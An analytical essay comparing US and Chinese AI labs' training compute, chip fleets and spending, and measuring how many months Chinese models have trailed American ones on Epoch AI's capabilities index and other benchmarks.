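The ratio between the largest US and Chinese training runs rose more than twelvefold in seven months and then stopped rising. Most of the increase came from Grok 3, which took the ratio from 1.6 to 14 in February 2025. Doubao-pro has as much effect in the other direction, because without it the largest Chinese run in the table at the start of 2025 would be DeepSeek-V3, and the ratio would begin at 12. Epoch AI used the ten largest models in each group partly to avoid relying on so few data points, and its estimate of about eight for January 2025 is a better guide than either number.

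Between each country's most capable models, the ratio of US to Chinese training compute rose only from 10 to 14, which would lengthen the capability lag by about six weeks. Even that small rise is uncertain, because three Chinese models from the second half of 2025 have almost identical capability scores but very different compute estimates. The ratio of 14 compares GPT-5 with Qwen3-235B Thinking. Using Qwen3-Max instead gives 4.4, and using Kimi K2 Thinking gives 16.

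Nobody outside Anthropic can fill in the last cell with confidence. If Kimi K3 took 2.1 × 10²⁵ operations to train and Fable 5 took 2.9 × 10²⁶, the ratio would still be 14. Fable 5 would then have taken less compute than Grok 3 did 16 months earlier. That is possible, since GPT-5 also took much less than Grok 3, and scaling01 thinks Fable 5 is probably a smaller model distilled from Mythos Preview. If Fable 5 instead took 10²⁷ operations, the ratio would be about 50.

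Training compute is weak evidence against Epoch AI researcher Anson Ho's guess, which is about overall compute. Epoch AI found that final training runs take only a minority of the labs' research compute, so the ratio between American and Chinese runs can rise just because American labs put a larger share of their chips into single runs. The known figures could also understate the gap, because the missing American runs may be the biggest, but large Chinese runs could be missing too. Epoch AI warned in its 2025 study that it may overlook more models from China, and Ho has seen signs that Alibaba is releasing more of its models without their weights.

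### Why the largest run isn't always the best model

The two sets of ratios differ because a smaller training run can produce a better model. GPT-5, for example, is better than Grok 4 but came from a smaller run. GPT-4.5, a very large model that OpenAI released in February 2025, disappointed many people. In Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, Josh You of Epoch AI says he believes OpenAI considered GPT-4.5 worse at coding than an earlier, smaller Claude model.

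Earlier GPT models had each been roughly a hundred times larger than the one before, but OpenAI then broke this pattern with GPT-5. Transformer calculates that continuing it would have required 10²⁷ operations for GPT-5's main training run. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used about a fifteenth of that. A smaller model also costs less to run for each user.

Training compute has therefore grown much more slowly for the best American models than for the largest. Compute grew about 3.9x a year from GPT-4 to Grok 4, but only 1.6x a year from GPT-4 to GPT-5. The 5x rate used earlier in the lag formula describes the largest runs, so it may be too high for the models that set the capability frontier. If it is, better methods must account for more of the frontier's progress, and it matters more how quickly Chinese labs copy them.

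### Reinforcement learning after the main run

Since late 2024, much of the improvement in methods has come from reinforcement learning, which developers use to turn an ordinary language model into a reasoning model. The model attempts many problems, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes successful kinds of attempt more likely. The compute needed depends on how many attempts the model makes and how long they are. Estimating training compute by multiplying parameters by the tokens in the main training run omits this compute.

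The effect on capability can be large. Alibaba released the first version of Qwen3-235B in April 2025 and the Thinking version in July. Epoch AI lists the same training compute for both, but the Thinking version scores six points higher on the capabilities index, or about five months of progress at the frontier's recent pace. It also matches the non-reasoning version of Qwen3-Max, which took about three times as much compute. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scores slightly higher than Grok 3 with about one-ninetieth of the compute.

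US and Chinese labs adopted reasoning models at different times. This could distort any comparison between them from late 2024 to mid-2025, when the ratio of compute between their largest training runs rose fastest.

Epoch AI's estimates also don't treat the later training consistently. Its figure for DeepSeek-R1 is 18 percent higher than the one for DeepSeek-V3, the model R1 was built on. Its figure for Kimi K2 Thinking is about 40 percent higher than the calculation for Kimi K2's main run, presumably because it includes some later training. Its estimate for o1 assumes that OpenAI started from GPT-4o and that the later training took relatively little compute. If that training took as much as the main run, o1 used 20 times as much compute as DeepSeek-R1 instead of 10 times.

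DeepSeek's latest method makes training compute even harder to count. According to *DeepSeek-V4*, the company trained a separate expert model for each of several fields, such as mathematics and coding, using worked examples and then reinforcement learning. It then trained a single model to match the experts' predictions on text that the single model wrote itself. A full count would include the compute used to train the experts and to produce their predictions in the last stage, but the table's figure of 9.7 × 10²⁴ operations excludes both. Similarly, if Anthropic did distill Fable 5 from Mythos Preview, Fable 5's own training run could be fairly small even though it depended on a much larger one.

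## What individual labs can spend and use

Ho's guess is about all the compute a developer can use, which is much more than one training run takes and much less than a country's whole chip stock. American labs now disclose enough to make reasonable estimates of this total. For Chinese labs, the main evidence is two companies' listing documents and the leaked transcript of one investor meeting.

### The five largest American labs

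Epoch AI estimates the compute that five American labs use for research, training and serving customers, whether they own the chips or rent them. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) also gives estimates for a year earlier:

| Lab | End of 2024 (H100e) | End of 2025 (H100e) | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 386,000 | 1,743,000 | 4.5x |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 | 1,583,000 | 3.8x |
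| Anthropic | 209,000 | 1,190,000 | 5.7x |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 | 996,000 | 4.0x |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 | 615,000 | 3.0x |
| All five | 1,466,000 | 6,127,000 | 4.2x |

The five labs grew 4.2-fold in a year when the world's stock grew about 2.6-fold.

OpenAI has published the electrical power of its data centers, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. To estimate OpenAI's chip fleet from these figures, Epoch AI assumes that each year's additions match the mix of chips Nvidia had recently been selling. It estimates that the fleet grew 17-fold in two years, from 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023. Epoch AI also made an estimate from OpenAI's reported cloud bills, which were $6.8 billion in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. This gives almost the same fleet for the end of 2025 but a larger one, 506,000 H100e, for the end of 2024.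 The fleet therefore grew 3.2-fold in 2025 according to the estimate from cloud bills, compared with 4.5-fold according to the estimate from power.

The other estimates are weaker. The 2025 figure for Anthropic starts from a memo in which OpenAI told investors how much electrical power its rival had. For Google and Meta, Epoch AI has to guess how the parent company divides its chips between its AI lab and other uses, such as cloud customers and advertising. It puts DeepMind's share of Google's running chips at a little under half in 2025 and between a quarter and three-quarters in 2024.

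Anthropic's spending is better documented. It spent $433 million on compute and infrastructure in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to Epoch AI. Its prospectus shows $7.33 billion for 2025, three times the 2024 figure, as Reuters' *Anthropic's IPO filings* reports. Growth then sped up in the first nine months of 2026, when Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* reports that spending rose by $14.4 billion, or 329 percent, over the same period of 2025, which means it went from about $4.4 billion to $18.8 billion.

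Much of this money goes to serving customers. OpenAI spent about $5 billion on research compute in 2024 and $8 billion in 2025, a 60 percent rise, while its total bill rose 2.4-fold. Research compute produces better models, so it probably matters more than the total for the capability gap. A Chinese lab that increased its spending on research compute by 60 percent in 2025 would have matched OpenAI's growth in research compute, if both faced the same change in prices.

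### Z.ai and MiniMax

Denain and Wu put research compute spending at $216 million for Z.ai and $141 million for MiniMax. OpenAI's $5 billion is 23 and 35 times as much, but the figures cover different periods: calendar 2024 for OpenAI, July 2024 to June 2025 for Z.ai, and October 2024 to September 2025 for MiniMax. If OpenAI's spending rose steadily toward its 2025 level, it spent about $6.3 billion during Z.ai's twelve months and $7.1 billion during MiniMax's, which raises the ratios to 29 and 50.

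Epoch AI also breaks down the two companies' spending over shorter periods, but its figures are hard to reconcile with Denain and Wu's. It lists $142 million of research compute for MiniMax in the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for the full twelve months that include them, so the two figures must measure different things. For Z.ai it lists $183 million in the first half of 2025, which would leave only $33 million of Denain and Wu's total for the half-year before. Z.ai's spending may have grown more than fivefold in six months, but the MiniMax mismatch makes that subtraction unreliable. The accounts therefore give a rough size for the compute gap in 2025 but no usable growth rate.

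The next table scales the shorter periods up to a full year.

| 2025, annual rate | Research compute | Research and serving users |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $8 billion | $16.3 billion |
| Anthropic | $4.1 billion | $6.8 billion |
| Z.ai | $366 million | $384 million |
| MiniMax | $189 million | $240 million |
| **Ratios** | | |
| OpenAI to Z.ai | 22 | 42 |
| OpenAI to MiniMax | 42 | 68 |
| Anthropic to Z.ai | 11 | 18 |
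| Anthropic to MiniMax | 22 | 28 |

The gap is smaller in research compute than in total compute because the Chinese startups had few customers. Serving users took 5 percent of Z.ai's compute spending and 21 percent of MiniMax's, compared with 40 percent at Anthropic and about half at OpenAI. If the startups win more customers, they will need many more chips to keep doing the same amount of research.

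Spending is also an imperfect measure of compute. Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was 42 percent of OpenAI's, yet Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic ended the year with 68 percent as much compute. Anthropic may have added most of its chips late in the year, and the Google and Amazon chips it uses heavily may be cheaper than Nvidia's. With an error of that size, a spending ratio of 22 could correspond to a compute ratio of 14 or 35. Denain and Wu also note that Z.ai's spending figure covers only fees to outside providers, not servers that Z.ai owns or leases.

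### DeepSeek and the larger Chinese companies

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, spoke to investors in May 2026, and a transcript leaked in July. According to *梁文锋3万字融资会议实录（金句版）* (凤凰网科技, 2026), a summary on a Chinese technology site, DeepSeek has computing power equivalent to 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips and is trying to catch up with American labs using a twentieth of their compute. An investor in DeepSeek vouched for the transcript in *梁文锋3小时44分钟闭门会聊了什么？* (李 and 温, 2026), an article in a Chinese business newspaper, but DeepSeek didn't answer the newspaper's questions.

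Those two numbers are not very consistent. Twenty times 20,000 is 400,000, which is close to OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2024 but less than a quarter of its fleet a year later, when the ratio was 87. Huawei chips could explain part of the difference. Cunningham (2026) reports in *The DeepSeek Leak and China's AI Hardware Claims* that Liang said Huawei had allocated DeepSeek about 16,000 accelerators, equal to about 4,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips. If the 20,000 excludes these accelerators, they add about 10,000 H100e and the ratio falls to about 58.

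DeepSeek's fleet in earlier years is unknown, but its V3 model gives a rough minimum. Finishing V3's 2.79 million H800-hours within three months required about 1,300 chips. Legal H800 sales ended in October 2023, so DeepSeek probably had those chips by the end of that year, unless it bought them from smugglers. If DeepSeek had grown 17-fold over the next two years, as OpenAI did, to reach 20,000 H100e, it would have started with about 1,200, too few for the V3 run, let alone experiments and users. DeepSeek has probably grown more slowly than OpenAI. If it started with 5,000 H100e, for example, the ratio of OpenAI's compute to DeepSeek's rose from about 20 to 87, which adds about six months to the lag at the growth rates used earlier (5x a year for compute and 3x for methods).

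New funding could change this. DeepSeek raised more than 50 billion yuan, or about $7 billion, in its first outside round. Renting 20,000 H100e at $2 an hour costs about $350 million a year, so DeepSeek can now pay for a much larger fleet if it can find the chips. American labs still spend far more. OpenAI expects to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, so DeepSeek's entire round would cover about seven weeks of that spending. Moonshot AI raised $3.5 billion in its latest round, which is what Anthropic spent on compute about every five weeks in the third quarter of 2026.

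ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent almost certainly have far more chips than any of these startups, but there is no available estimate of how many their AI labs can use. ChinaTalk's *The DeepSeek Thesis* reports that Huawei allocated more chips to "bigger internet companies", probably these three, than to DeepSeek. Liang said those companies needed Huawei's chips more because DeepSeek could get some "noncompliant" chips. Epoch AI read more than 1,600 job postings from six Chinese AI companies, including ByteDance and Alibaba, and found that the companies still rely on Nvidia while exploring domestic alternatives. The most important comparison for Ho's guess is between the best-equipped lab in each country, and it can't be made without a figure for the Chinese lab. The ratio of OpenAI's compute to ByteDance's could be far lower than the ratio of OpenAI's to DeepSeek's.

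### Experiments and final runs

Final training runs took a minority of research compute spending at OpenAI, Z.ai and MiniMax, but MiniMax's share (22.6 percent) was roughly twice that of either other lab. In principle, a follower should be able to spend a larger share on final runs than a leader, because it can skip many of the leader's experiments by reading about methods that work, hearing rumors about them, or training on the leader's outputs.

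MiniMax is a weak example because a single model accounts for much of its high share. Denain and Wu attribute about 40 percent of its final training compute to Hailuo 02, a video generator whose cost they could only place between $5 million and $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share is about 12 percent, which is an underestimate because the research budget used to calculate it still includes work on video. Z.ai's share is close to OpenAI's. These estimates cover only three companies and have wide error bars, and they give little sign that Chinese labs can skip the experiments.

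Cunningham estimates that 50,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could complete the main training run of a model like Kimi K3 in about seven weeks. But that run may use a fifth or less of the compute that the whole project needs. Cunningham thinks a lab would need 50,000 to 100,000 of these chips for much of a year to complete the whole project.

Liang estimated that training a model as large as the biggest American ones would take 50,000 Nvidia GB300s or 200,000 Huawei 950s, not counting chips for research. That many GB300s equal roughly 125,000 H100e, six times the fleet he described. OpenAI's fleet at the end of 2025 was 14 times that requirement, so it could have done such a training run and kept more than 90 percent of its compute for experiments and customers.

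### How each country divides its chips

RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) explains how a country with much less compute can still train competitive models. The country can give a few high-priority projects as much compute as they need, and the shortage then limits how many companies can train such models at once.

The leading American labs' share of the national stock is rising quickly. OpenAI's fleet was equal to about 6 percent of the stock at the end of 2023, 8 percent a year later and 13 percent at the end of 2025. The five labs' combined share rose from 31 percent to 45 percent in 2025. These shares are approximate because the fleets include only chips in operation, while the stock also includes chips awaiting installation.

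If the national ratio had stayed the same since 2023 and China's best-equipped lab had kept a fixed share of Chinese chips, OpenAI's ratio to that lab would still have doubled, adding about three months to the lag. Chips can also move between labs without changing the national total. In May 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center and part of Colossus 2 for $1.25 billion a month. Colossus 1 has about 280,000 H100e, or 14 times Liang's figure for DeepSeek.

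The American labs can't increase their share of the world's AI compute forever. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the combined share of OpenAI and Anthropic at 15 to 20 percent of working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started at 20 percent and their compute grew a third faster than the world's each year, their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80 percent after five.

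Chinese compute appears to be more scattered. DeepSeek's 20,000 H100e are less than 1 percent of the 2.8 million that Zakaria estimates Chinese companies own or rent. Meituan, best known for food delivery, said it trained its LongCat 2.0 model on more than 50,000 domestic chips. Cunningham thinks these were probably Ascend 910B-class chips, which would put the cluster at about 20,000 H100e, as much as DeepSeek has in total. On benchmarks, LongCat 2.0 scores near Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, below the leading systems.

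Liang told investors that too many Chinese companies are building basic models, which spreads resources thinly and wastes some of them. He expects most to give up, and thinks two large companies and two small ones might be enough. A Chinese lab with a tenth of the country's compute would have 280,000 H100e, about a sixth of what OpenAI had at the end of 2025. China could therefore greatly narrow the gap between labs by concentrating its compute in fewer of them, without obtaining any more chips.

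Pooling these chips would be difficult, though. The Chinese total includes old A100s, H20s, which are better suited to serving models than training them, and chips in rented data centers abroad. Chips from different makers use different software and connections, so Cunningham thinks they can't simply work together on one training run. The weaker chips could handle experiments and customer requests, which would free the best clusters for training.

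Money may also limit how far Chinese labs can concentrate compute. Epoch AI finds that six leading Chinese AI companies together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. ByteDance and Alibaba can pay for AI research out of other businesses, but startups depend on investors. MiniMax, for example, had $53 million in revenue and $314 million in expenses in the first nine months of 2025.

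### What Chinese lab leaders say

Lin Junyang, technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, put the American compute advantage at ten to a hundred times at the Beijing conference in January 2026. He added that meeting daily demand uses the vast majority of Chinese compute and leaves little for research, according to eWeek's *Chinese Tech Leaders Temper Expectations in Global AI Race* (2026). That may well be true of Alibaba, which has a large cloud business, but at Z.ai serving users took only a twentieth of compute spending. Lin's range covers every ratio in the table of 2025 spending and the ratio of 87 between OpenAI and DeepSeek.

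Tang Jie, the co-founder and chief scientist of Z.ai, said at the same event that the capability gap may be widening, since American companies have many models they haven't released. Outsiders can't check this, and it isn't direct evidence of whether the compute ratio has changed.

Liang was the most explicit about cause. He told investors that every difference they could see between the two countries, in talent, models or applications, came down to computing resources. Reports differ on how far behind he thinks China is. *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng says China trails US AI* (Li, 2026) gives six to 18 months, while the Chinese summary gives 12 to 18. Dinheiro Vivo's *DeepSeek diz que computação é maior desvantagem da China face aos EUA* reports that DeepSeek wants to cut its lag to between three and six months.

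With the growth rates used earlier, a twentyfold compute ratio gives a lag of 13 months if labs share methods immediately and 16 months if new methods take six months to reach China. Both are within Liang's 12 to 18 months. This agreement is weak evidence, because his own chip count implies a ratio of 87, which gives a lag of 20 to 22 months.

All three men had reasons to stress a shortage of compute, which is a more comfortable explanation for trailing than a shortage of talent or ideas. Lin's team had to compete with Alibaba's customers for chips. Liang was raising money, and investors are more likely to pay if money can close the gap. He also said that China is nowhere near the point where larger models stop helping, and ChinaTalk observes that a follower has reason to hope the race is far from over.

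Chinese labs also had reasons to play down the chip shortage. Z.ai had listed its shares in Hong Kong that same month, when a founder would normally want to sound confident about catching up. Chinese labs also presumably don't want to strengthen the American case for export controls by saying that chip shortages hold China back. Liang believed he was speaking privately, and one of his more specific claims holds up fairly well. Cunningham finds that four Ascend 950s to one Nvidia GB300 is a reasonable rate for serving users, although for training large models it is more like eight or ten to one.

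The leaders' statements are decent evidence that the compute gap between labs is large and that it hurts the labs with less compute. They are much less useful for judging whether the gap has been stable, because none of the leaders gave a compute ratio for two different dates. Lin's range is also so wide that the ratio could double three times and still fall within it.

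## How far Chinese models have trailed

Premise 3 of Ho's argument is that the capability lag has been roughly constant. Epoch AI found an average lag of seven months through the end of 2025, and the same calculation with newer scores gives almost the same average for the first eight months of 2026. However, the measurement is too coarse to rule out a lasting change of two or three months, and some other measures put the lag at weeks.

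### How the index works

The ECI puts models that took different tests on one scale. Epoch AI assumes that each model has a capability C, and that each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α. The model's expected score on the benchmark is then:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α·(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent, and the slope determines how quickly scores rise with capability. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 150 and a slope of 0.2, a model at 140 would score 12 percent, one at 160 would score 88 percent, and every model above 180 would score over 99 percent. This benchmark would be good for ranking models near 150 but useless for ranking those above 180.

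Epoch AI estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, choosing the values that best reproduce the recorded scores. A model doesn't need a score on every benchmark, because models with scores on both an easy and a hard benchmark connect the two, but Epoch AI requires at least four benchmark results for each model. The zero point is arbitrary, but differences between scores are meaningful. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. When the index launched, five points corresponded to roughly a doubling of a model's time horizon, the evaluation group METR's measure of the length of task (in human working time) that a model can complete half the time.

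Epoch AI fits all the scores together, so new results can change old scores. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 2.2 points behind o3. By September 2026, the difference was 0.6 points, although neither model had changed. In November 2026, Epoch AI switched to a new statistical method, so scores from before and after the switch may not be fully comparable.

A single number also hides differences between skills. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* gives an extreme example: most people do almost perfectly on abstract visual puzzles and little better than chance on expert-level science questions, while many models do the opposite, so no single scale can rank both groups correctly. Similarly, a Chinese model can match the best American models at building web pages but be far behind them in mathematics.

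### From scores to months

Epoch AI measures the lag discussed so far by looking backward. For each day, it takes the best Chinese model released by then and finds the last leading American model that was no better, treating scores within one point as equal. The maximum lag of 14 months runs from GPT-4's release in March 2023 to May 2024, when a Chinese model first matched it.

That maximum is partly due to a slow year in the United States. GPT-4 kept the top score for 352 days, according to Epoch AI, while later leaders have kept it for a median of about seven weeks. Claude 3 Opus, which overtook GPT-4 in February 2024, scored only 0.3 points higher. A Chinese model that matched GPT-4 that spring did so 14 months after GPT-4's release, but American models had been clearly better than GPT-4 for only a few weeks.

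Scaling01 handles this problem by giving a range. The upper end is the time since the release of the last leading American model that the Chinese model matched, and the lower end is the time since the release of the next leading American model. In July 2026, this put Kimi K3 between GPT-5.3 Codex and GPT-5.4 Pro, or 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Comparing straight lines fitted to each country's best models gave a lag of 6.1 months.

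The table shows the results of both ways of counting, using the scores that Epoch AI used in September 2026 and the same one-point tolerance. It also shows the average gap in ECI points between the two countries' best models.

| Period | Months since the last American leader matched | Months since the next American leader | Distance in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| June to December 2024 | 10.6 | 3.4 | 6.6 |
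| 2025 | 6.3 | 4.1 | 5.5 |
| January to August 2026 | 7.3 | 6.0 | 8.2 |

The lag is shorter than in 2024 when counted from the last leader matched, but longer when counted from the next leader. The two columns of months have moved closer together because American labs now release new leaders more often. The midpoint between them is 7.0 months in 2024, 5.2 in 2025 and 6.7 in 2026, which fits a roughly constant lag.

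### How long American leaders stay ahead

The forward-looking lag is how long China will take to match today's best American model. It is the more useful number for policy because it is how long American companies could pause before losing their lead. Qian quotes Anthropic's Dario Amodei arguing that they can slow down only by as much as that lead. The two lags are equal if both countries progress at the same steady rate, but the forward-looking lag is longer if China progresses more slowly. For example, China would close an eight-point gap in seven months at 14 points a year but would need almost 10 months at 10 points a year.

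The lag behind current models has to be forecast. Scaling01 estimated that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, would score 161, and that China's overall trend would reach this score in March 2027, 11 months after the announcement, with a 90 percent range of nine to 14 months. The individual trends for Moonshot AI and Z.ai would reach it in a little under nine months.

For older American models, the time until a Chinese model overtook them is known. The next table lists every American model that had the top score when it came out and that a Chinese model had overtaken by September 2026. It again uses Epoch AI's September scores, but this time does not count near ties.

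| Chinese model | Released | ECI | American leaders it overtook | Months since their release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | September 2024 | 129.1 | GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o | 18, 7, 5, 4 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | 133.1 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 6 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | 139.7 | o1-mini | 4 |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | 144.8 | o1, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7, 4 |
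| Kimi K2.5 | January 2026 | 148.2 | o3, o3-pro | 9, 8 |
| GLM-5.1 | April 2026 | 150.9 | GPT-5, GPT-5 Pro | 8, 6 |
| Qwen3.7-Max | May 2026 | 153.6 | Gemini 3 Pro | 6 |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | 157.3 | GPT-5.2 Pro, GPT-5.3 Codex | 7, 5 |

Apart from GPT-4, every leading American model stayed ahead of all Chinese models for four to nine months. This is probably the best evidence for premise 3, because it doesn't depend on which of the two ways of counting is used.

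### From DeepSeek-V4 to the end of 2026

Chinese models improved quickly in 2026, but so did American ones. DeepSeek-V4-Pro, released in April, scored 149.2, which the American trend line had reached about nine months earlier. Another Chinese model, Kimi K2.6, had scored 151.0 four days before. In July, Kimi K3 reduced the lag more than most releases do. Epoch AI eventually scored it at 157.3, almost two points above scaling01's preliminary estimate. That score puts K3 about five months behind the American trend line and leaves the range of 4.4 to 5.3 months unchanged.

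Some people concluded that the gap had closed. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argued in a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI" that K3 had overturned the conventional estimate of a six-to-eight-month lag, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. The lag grows by a day every day until China releases a better model, then drops suddenly, so it always looks smallest just after a strong Chinese release such as K3. No Chinese model beat K3 in August (Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 Max scored 156.4 and an updated DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 155.2), so by September 1 the lag had grown back to between 5.9 and 6.8 months.

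There is less evidence for the autumn. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* attributes the estimate of six to seven months to an Epoch AI comparison of Z.ai's GLM 5.3 with Claude Opus 5.5. Opus 5.5 wasn't the best American model by then, because Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra topped the index in November. The article also projects that the lag might reach nine months if American labs manage to block distillation. A lag that long is plausible, since it would have reached nine to 10 months by early December if China had released nothing better than Kimi K3. Moonshot has since released Kimi K3.1 Pro, so the true lag is presumably shorter.

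Models with published weights provide a rough check, because nearly all leading Chinese models are in that group. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the best closed models by an average of three months from January 2023 to October 2025, and by four months from January to May 2026. Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind* reports the same four-month figure from Mozilla in September. These lags are shorter than the lags for Chinese models partly because Meta's American Llama models led the group in 2024. Epoch AI's rule is also more lenient here, since it counts a model as having caught up unless it is significantly worse. Requiring a higher score raises the 2026 figure to six months. The change from three to four months is too small to suggest that the lag has moved much.

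### The same lag is now a larger distance

A steady lag in months has meant a growing capability gap. As calculated earlier, a seven-month lag equaled about 3.5 ECI points before reasoning models and equals about eight now. The actual scores show a similar change. The best American model led the best Chinese one by an average of 4.5 points in the summer of 2024, just before OpenAI released its first reasoning models, and by 8.2 points in the first eight months of 2026.

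At five points per doubling of the time horizon, a 3.5-point lead means the American model can complete tasks about 1.6 times as long. An eight-point lead means it can complete tasks about three times as long. The conversion dates from 2025 and may have changed, but scaling01 reaches a similar estimate by a different method. If time horizons double every four months, a seven-month lead means the leading model can complete tasks 3.4 times as long.

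How much the distance has grown depends on the measure. Epoch AI's earlier analysis, *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, found that progress on the index accelerated by 90 percent in April 2024, which would make seven months worth a little under seven points. On METR's time horizons, the acceleration was only 40 percent and came in October 2024. The distance grew by every measure, so the gap can be widening in points while remaining stable in months.

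### Measures that show a smaller gap

Stanford University's AI Index 2026 puts the gap between the best American and Chinese models at 2.7 percent on Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous models' answers and vote for the better one. The percentage is hard to interpret because Arena's ratings, like chess ratings, have an arbitrary zero. If the top rating is about 1,500, the gap is about 40 points, and voters prefer the American model's answer about 56 percent of the time. Arena measures which answers people prefer, and people often ask questions that both models can answer well, so two models can be nearly tied even if one can solve far harder problems.

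In July, Kimi K3 took first place in Arena's ranking for front-end code, the part of a website that users see, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. It scored 1,679 points to Claude Fable 5's 1,631, a gap that means voters would prefer K3's page to Fable 5's about 57 percent of the time. But K3 solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of expert-level mathematics, while some American models solved close to 90 percent.

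K3 also looked very close on the Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* gives the July scores as 60 for Fable 5, 59 for GPT-5.6 Sol and 57 for K3. Scaling01 converts these scores into a lag of only 1.2 to 1.6 months, or 2.9 months using fitted trends. Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 if these trends continued, according to Scaling01, but would never do so if the ECI trends continued.

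The two indexes weight skills differently. Artificial Analysis chooses the weights for its own index and gives 58 percent to agent tasks and short coding problems. Scaling01 considers the index a good measure of everyday usefulness but a poor one of general capability. Developers can also improve models quickly on these tasks with reinforcement learning, because a program can often check the results.

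By late November, Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. The gap had grown from three points to 18, but China didn't necessarily fall behind that fast. K3.1 Pro scored 10 points lower than its predecessor had in July, almost certainly because Artificial Analysis had changed its method since then. Tom's Hardware notes that Chinese models do worse on some of the added tests, including one that measures how often a model makes things up. If a change of method can widen the gap this much, the measured gap depends at least as much on the choice of tests as on the models.

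In government tests of hacking ability, the gap was closer to the ECI's figure. The UK's AI Security Institute runs simulated attacks on computer networks in which a model can use up to 100 million tokens. In these tests, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, only matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. But on many of the coding benchmarks that Z.ai itself reported, GLM-5.2 was close to Claude Opus 4.8, which was less than three weeks older.

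### Tuned benchmarks and withheld models

The GLM-5.2 results could mean that Chinese developers tune their models to public benchmarks. Epoch AI warns of the same problem in open-weight models generally, which tend to do worse than closed models on private tests. The ECI may therefore understate the Chinese lag. Developers can also choose which results to publish. Moonshot reported results on 35 benchmarks for Kimi K3, but scaling01 points out that none covered hacking, biology or serious mathematics. K3 beat Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35, but Fable 5 on only 12.

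Chinese models have had mixed results on tests that developers can't prepare for. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 came second to Fable 5, with 1,543 points to 1,574, on AA-Briefcase, a fully private set of office tasks from Artificial Analysis. But on a coding test in Surge AI's *DAYJOB* that measures judgment in unfamiliar systems, Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 16.7 percent and Claude Sonnet 5.5 50.6 percent. Google's Gemini 4 Argon did no better than the Chinese model, so a low score there isn't by itself evidence that a model was tuned for public tests. Such tuning probably explains some of why Chinese models score close to American ones on public coding tests, but K3 is clearly strong at some kinds of work that nobody could have tuned it for.

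American companies also have models that the public can't use. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026. Anthropic announced it on April 7 but limited access to selected partners. If scaling01's estimate of 161 for Mythos is right, no public model matched it until OpenAI released GPT-5.5 Pro on April 23, about two weeks after the announcement and two months after Mythos was first used internally. In July, scaling01 suspected that Anthropic and OpenAI were holding back still stronger models, and said that American labs' longer safety testing could add another month to their lead. Chinese labs have unreleased models too, but they tend to test for less time before release.

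The true lag may therefore be a month or two longer than the measured one. This matters for premise 3 only if the delay between finishing and releasing American models has changed. A constant two-month delay would make the lag two months longer than it looks but just as steady. But if American labs used to release models immediately and now wait two months, a lag that looks constant has grown by two months. The evidence on Mythos makes it plausible that the delay has grown, but dates of first internal use are known for too few older models to test this.

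### How large a change the data could detect

Errors in the scores make the measured lags imprecise. Kimi K3's 90 percent interval runs from 154.7 to 159.7. With the frontier rising 14 points a year, that is about two months in either direction, though some of the error is common to all models and cancels out in comparisons. GPT-4's interval is almost twice as wide, and the frontier was rising less than half as fast then, so the same calculation gives about nine months in either direction. Lag estimates for 2023 and early 2024 are therefore too uncertain to be of much use.

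Small differences in score can also change the lag by months. In the September scores, DeepSeek-V3.2 was 1.04 points behind o3-pro, just too far to match it under the one-point rule. If it had scored 0.04 points more, its lag on release would have been 5.7 months instead of 7.5.

The waiting times in the table of overtaken models give a more direct test, and they show no clear change in the lag. The first seven American leaders after GPT-4 stayed ahead for 5.4 months on average and the next seven for 7.1 months, but including GPT-4 in the first group raises its average to 7.0 months. The 15 waits also come from only eight Chinese releases and typically differ from the average by about a month and a half, so comparing the earlier four releases with the later four has a margin of error of two to three months.

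At the growth rates used earlier, doubling the compute ratio adds about three months to the lag. If nothing else changed, the capability record is therefore good evidence against a fourfold change in the ratio since 2024, but a doubling would be barely detectable. The estimated changes in the national ratio, whether or not they include smuggled and rented chips, would shift the lag by two months or less, so the steady lag can't show which estimate is right.

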